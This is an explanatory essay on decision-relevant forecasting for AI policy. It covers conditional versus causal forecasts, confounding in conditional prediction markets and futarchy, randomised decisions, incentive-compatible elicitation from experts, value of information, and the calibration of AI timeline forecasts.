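### What adoption reveals and what a policy causes

Answering the question about a lottery requires a causal forecast, which estimates what would happen if someone imposed the policy. Forecasters more often estimate what is likely given that a government has adopted it. The two forecasts can differ because a government's reasons for adopting a policy are themselves evidence about the outcome.

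Suppose a government is considering a licensing law for the largest AI models. There is a 20 percent chance that the danger from AI is high. The government has an 80 percent chance of passing the law if the danger is high and a 10 percent chance if it is low. Without the law, the chance of a serious accident is 40 percent if the danger is high and 4 percent if it is low. The law cuts these accident risks by a quarter, to 30 and 3 percent.

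Of 1,000 futures, 200 have high danger and 800 have low danger. The government passes the law in 160 of the high-danger futures and 80 of the low-danger ones. Accidents occur in about 50 of those 240 futures, or 21 percent, and in about 45 of the other 760, or 5.9 percent. Because the two groups differ in danger, the analyst finds the law's effect by applying it to all 1,000 futures, then to none, and comparing the results.

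| Forecast of accident risk | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Given news of the government's choice | 21% | 5.9% |
| If someone imposed the choice regardless of the danger | 8.4% | 11.2% |

News that the law has passed should make people more worried about an accident, even though the law makes them safer. The upper row shows how likely an accident is given that news, which statisticians write as P(accident | law). An expected-value ranking of the law needs the lower row, which shows how likely an accident is if the law is put in place by intervention, written as P(accident | do(law)).

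The analyst can calculate the law's effect on accident risk by asking forecasters for the risk at each level of danger, with and without the law, and weighting their answers by the chance of each level. This works only if the levels capture everything that affects both the government's decision and the accident. She must also avoid grouping futures by something the law changes, such as how carefully companies test their models, because that would hide part of the law's benefit.

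Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. They argue that decision makers have made little use of forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how decisions would affect outcomes. Forecasters have to be asked what would happen if the policy were imposed. Otherwise their answers will mix the policy's effect with the effects of the circumstances that usually lead to it. Timelines conditional on "no deliberate slowdown" are ambiguous in the same way, since nobody may have slowed AI down because progress was already too slow to alarm anyone.

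### The dispute over conditional markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price approximates its probability. A conditional market cancels every trade unless a second event happens, such as a law passing. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose a measure of welfare and conditional markets select the policies expected to raise it.

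Conditional market prices reflect what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause, as *Prediction Markets are Confounded* argued in 2015. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, gives the example of a market whose price implied an 18 percent chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Related prices implied a 5.4 percent chance if it did not. Dynomight thinks the main reason for the difference was probably that NATO and Russian planes might clash. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and therefore more likely to take other dangerous steps.

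Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight describes two coins. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the trades on the other. If traders expect to learn coin B's type before the market closes, a contract on B is worth close to $1, because trades on B will stand only if it turns out to always land heads. B's price therefore exceeds A's, although A is more likely to land heads. Traders on the prediction site Manifold tried the experiment, and *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price rose to 90 percent.

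In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices are misleading, but says this is because new information appears after traders set prices and before anyone decides. He proposes opening a market just before each possible decision and including waiting as an option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that decision makers should trade too, so that prices reflect what they know. He also argues from a set of simulated cases that serious distortions are rare.

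*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that a market can create the distortion by itself. If traders believe that the market approves wasteful monuments only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval of a half-billion-dollar bronze bull as a sign of prosperity. That raises the price of contracts on welfare if the bull is approved, so the market approves it even though it does slight harm. Because the belief comes true, nobody can profit by ignoring it.

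The example shows that this can happen, but not how often traders would settle on such a belief. The field evidence is thin. At Ford, staff traded on whether proposed features would appeal to customers if the company tested them, and the less promising features were badly overpriced. The essay suggests traders assumed that anything Ford chose to test must have some merit, but Ford may simply have cancelled some of those trades. In another Manifold experiment, traders used conditional markets to play rock-paper-scissors and won 4–3, when random play would have won half the time.

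The kind of distortion in the nuclear example seems hard to avoid in AI policy, because governments and companies act on information they keep secret. Hanson's remedy would require officials to trade on that information.

### Randomised decisions

If a policy is adopted at random, traders learn nothing from its adoption. Dynomight suggests that a decision maker roll a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 20, she lets the trades stand and flips a coin to decide whether to adopt the policy. Otherwise, she cancels the trades and chooses as she likes. Well-informed traders would then price the accident risk in the licensing example at 8.4 percent with the law and 11.2 percent without it.

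The cancellations are essential. If a coin flip decided 5 percent of cases but no trades were cancelled, the government's usual reasons would still explain nearly all adoptions, so the prices would move only from 21 and 5.9 percent to 19.8 and 6.1 percent. Hanson proposes instead to randomly reject about 5 percent of the policies that the market would otherwise have accepted, since failing to make a change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A commenter asked whether the market would also need to be conditional on the rejection being random. It would, because most rejections would still be based on the market's assessment of the policy.

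When trades are rarely settled, prices are also cheaper to manipulate. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives an example in which two contractors compete for government work. Trades are settled 1 percent of the time, and in the other 99 percent, officials pick the contractor with the higher market price 80 percent of the time. A bad contractor who props up its own price wins the work about 79 percent of the time and loses its trading money only 0.5 percent of the time. It could therefore afford to risk nearly 160 times what the contract is worth, while honest traders would rarely earn anything by correcting the price. Settling more trades would reduce the problem but would require making more decisions at random.

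Randomisation is better suited to small, reversible choices, such as which companies to audit first, and no government should use it to decide on an AI moratorium. Dynomight also proposes opening markets on a hundred possible policy trials, running five at random to settle the trades, and using prices in the other markets to choose further trials. Where randomising would be irresponsible, traders could bet on what happens if a vote is almost tied, as Hanson has suggested for elections. Whether a law passes is close to random when the vote is that close, though a narrow result may have effects of its own.

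### Experts whose forecasts decide the policy

Paying experts for accuracy creates a similar problem. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that nobody can score a forecast for an action the decision maker didn't take. Suppose an expert believes that one law has a 60 percent chance of success and another has 10 percent. She receives 1 minus the squared error of her forecast for whichever law the government picks. If she forecasts honestly, she earns an average of 0.76 if the government picks the better law and 0.91 if it picks the worse one, because the worse law's outcome is easier to predict. She can therefore gain by claiming that the better law has only a 5 percent chance, to make the worse one look better.

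*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a theorem by Chen and colleagues that such a market always rewards honesty only if the decision maker chooses at random and gives every option some chance. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes that the payment must also be adjusted for how likely the chosen option was to be picked. Suppose the government picks the law that looks better with 95 percent probability. It then divides the expert's score by 0.95 if it picks that law and by 0.05 if it picks the other. Her expected payment is the sum of her two scores, whichever law she makes look better, so she has no reason to lie.

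If the government randomises its decision, it must sometimes pass a law it expects to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of observable proxies instead, so that a forecaster's score doesn't depend on the decision. For an AI law, a proxy might be how many current models would pass its safety test. This avoids randomising, but a forecaster could predict the proxy well and still misjudge the law.

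Another option is to ask a single expert for a recommendation. *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that suitable payments can give the expert an incentive to recommend honestly for many kinds of decision maker. But *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* cites a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that, besides the recommendation, only the expected value of the recommended action can be elicited honestly. The analyst would not get the separate probabilities that other people need to check the ranking.

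### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even if no single decision depends on it. Sarma and colleagues note that predictions of early AGI can attract money and talent, which may make AGI arrive sooner. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, became a target that chipmakers planned around.

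Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving before year 8 if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points in the published figure prompt enough regulation to lower the chance by 4 points. Publishing 60 percent then lowers the chance to 36 percent. Only a forecast of about 43 percent would stay accurate once published, because 60 − 0.4 × 43 is about 43. A funder who relies on the published 60 percent would choose the quick programme, although the slow one is better at 36 percent.

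The analyst should tell forecasters whether to account for the reactions they expect their forecasts to cause. If the policy model already calculates how much regulation would delay AI, forecasters should leave that delay out of their forecasts, or the analyst will count it twice.

### The value of information

Better forecasts may be worth paying for, but only if they could change a choice. Economists have a general theory of this, which *My Best Idea* traces back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1928. The value of perfect information is

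E[maxₐ V(a, x)] − maxₐ E[V(a, x)],

the average result of choosing after learning x, minus the best average result of choosing without knowing it.

In the spending model, schedules A and B have the same expected score, about 0.175, at the break-even credence of 0.5625 in short timelines. A funder who could first learn which distribution was right would choose A if timelines were short, scoring 0.213, and B if they were medium, scoring 0.172. The expected score would then be 0.5625 × 0.213 + 0.4375 × 0.172 = 0.195, so knowing the right distribution before choosing would raise it by about 0.020.

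Restricting the choice to two schedules inflates this value. If the funder can also use the invented compromise schedule C, which scores 0.200 and 0.160, she can expect 0.1825 without any new information. Knowing which of the two distributions is right still gives her 0.195, so that knowledge is now worth only about 0.013. Learning the exact year would be worth more, because she could design a schedule for it.

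With only A and B available, a funder whose credence q in short timelines is below break-even chooses B. Perfect knowledge helps her only if timelines turn out to be short, so its value is 0.035q, which rises with q. Above break-even she chooses A, and the value of perfect knowledge is 0.045(1 − q), which falls as q rises. The value, which equals her expected loss from choosing the wrong option, therefore peaks at break-even. The table compares perfect knowledge with a report that identifies the right distribution 80 percent of the time.

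| Credence in short timelines | Choice without information | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | B | 0.0070 | 0 |
| 0.40 | B | 0.0140 | 0.0058 |
| 0.5625 | Either | 0.0197 | 0.0118 |
| 0.70 | A | 0.0135 | 0.0059 |
| 0.90 | A | 0.0045 | 0 |

If the funder's credence in short timelines is 0.9, a report in favour of medium timelines would lower it only to 0.69, and she would still choose A. A funder with a credence of 0.2 would still choose B after a report in favour of short timelines. Although these two funders disagree about the policy, neither would pay for the report, because only stronger evidence would change their choices.

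To estimate how much knowing one input is worth, the analyst finds the best policy for each value that input might take, averaging over the other inputs. For example, policy X yields 10 only if short timelines and fast takeoff both occur, while Y yields a fixed amount. In the table, the inputs are again independent, each with a probability of 0.5.

| Payoff of Y | Learning timelines only | Learning takeoff speed only | Learning both |
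|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When Y is worth 6, learning that timelines are short raises the expected value of X only to 5, so the analyst still picks Y. An agency that assessed research on each input separately would fund neither project, although the two together are worth 1. When Y is worth 3, adding the projects' separate values would overstate their combined value.

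The funder can also use the specimen answers to decide whether to wait. The forecaster gave AI a 46 percent chance of arriving before the slow programme is ready. Suppose the forecaster would raise this to 74 percent after a finding that AI had doubled the pace of research, and lower it to 37 percent if a year passed without one. With a 25 percent chance of such a finding, the revised forecasts average about 46 percent, which is consistent with the original forecast. The funder would choose the quick programme after such a finding and the slow one otherwise, for an expected value of 11.0, compared with 10 if she chose now. Waiting is worthwhile only if a year's delay reduces expected value by less than 1.

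### Track records

Nobody can yet compare forecasts of AGI's arrival with the actual date, so analysts can't use that comparison to decide whose forecasts deserve trust. Sarma and colleagues cite a study by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to forecasting AGI. AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, skilled forecasters often lack knowledge of the technology, and there is no evidence on how to weight the two groups.

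Analysts can partly test timeline forecasts as time passes. The short-timelines distribution in the spending model gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2025. If, for illustration, the medium distribution gave it 5 percent, an analyst with a credence of 0.5625 in short timelines should lower it to about 0.50 because AGI did not arrive by then. The analyst would have to recalculate the payoffs before using the new credence, because the funder also has less time left.

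For questions that do resolve, a proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecast p by (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster's true belief is q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. The way a tournament awards prizes can undo this. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* cites work by Witkowski and colleagues showing that forecasters exaggerate their probabilities when only the winner gets a prize.

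A forecaster can also score well on average but make errors near the threshold that determines a choice. Suppose the funder faces many similar choices between a slow and a quick programme. In half of them AI arrives early 40 percent of the time, and in the other half 90 percent of the time. The table shows the Brier penalty beyond that of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who can tell the two groups apart.

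| Forecaster | Forecast where the true rate is 40% | Forecast where it is 90% | Average extra penalty | Average loss to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 90% | 0.005 | 0.4 |
| H | 30% | 70% | 0.025 | 0 |

H's extra penalty is five times G's, but H always leads the funder to the better programme. G makes only one error, forecasting 50 percent instead of 40, but this crosses the 44 percent threshold, so the funder chooses the quick programme when the slow one is better by 0.8. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that bounded proper scoring rules can be built from simple ones that each depend on a single threshold. The Brier score gives every threshold between 0 and 1 the same weight, but the funder only needs to know which side of 44 percent the probability is on.

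Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed testing whether forecasts are decision calibrated for a set of possible payoffs. Forecasts pass if, for every decision rule that is best under some payoffs in the set, the average result a decision maker calculates from the forecasts equals the average she gets. She then can't do better by borrowing the rule of someone with different payoffs from the set. G fails this test. When G forecasts 50 percent, the funder expects the slow programme to trail by 1, but on average it would have led by 0.8.

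Adjusting the forecasts of image-recognition models to meet this standard improved decisions about skin lesions in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Later work has found limits to such checks. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient when the forecasts cover many possible outcomes, even with only two actions. Gopalan and colleagues found that no finite sample is enough to estimate how much decision makers could gain by adjusting yes-or-no forecasts in any way they like. The task becomes manageable if the adjustments must keep the forecasts in the same order, as when someone lowers all of G's 50 percent forecasts to 40.

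The main obstacle for AI policy is that there are too few cases. Zhao and colleagues stress that their guarantee applies to averages over many decisions, not to any single decision. Detecting G's ten-point error with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred independent questions on which G had forecast 50 percent.

The results from 2025 and 2026 fall far short of that number. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up and counts as AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, panel members who gave that an 81 percent chance of happening by 2040 receive a Brier penalty of 0.04, while those who gave it 30 percent receive 0.49. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of under 4 percent for the recent acceleration receive more than 0.92, though that penalty is less certain because the size of the acceleration is in doubt.

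Both cases suggest that forecasters underestimated recent progress, but people tend to remember forecasts that went badly wrong. Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts in both directions. According to Sarma and colleagues, he moved his AGI forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and by April 2026 he had brought his date for the automated coder forward again. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would produce more results. For these tournaments to help with the funder's choice, organisers would need to choose the questions before anyone knew the answers and include many on which forecasters were likely to give probabilities between about 35 and 55 percent.
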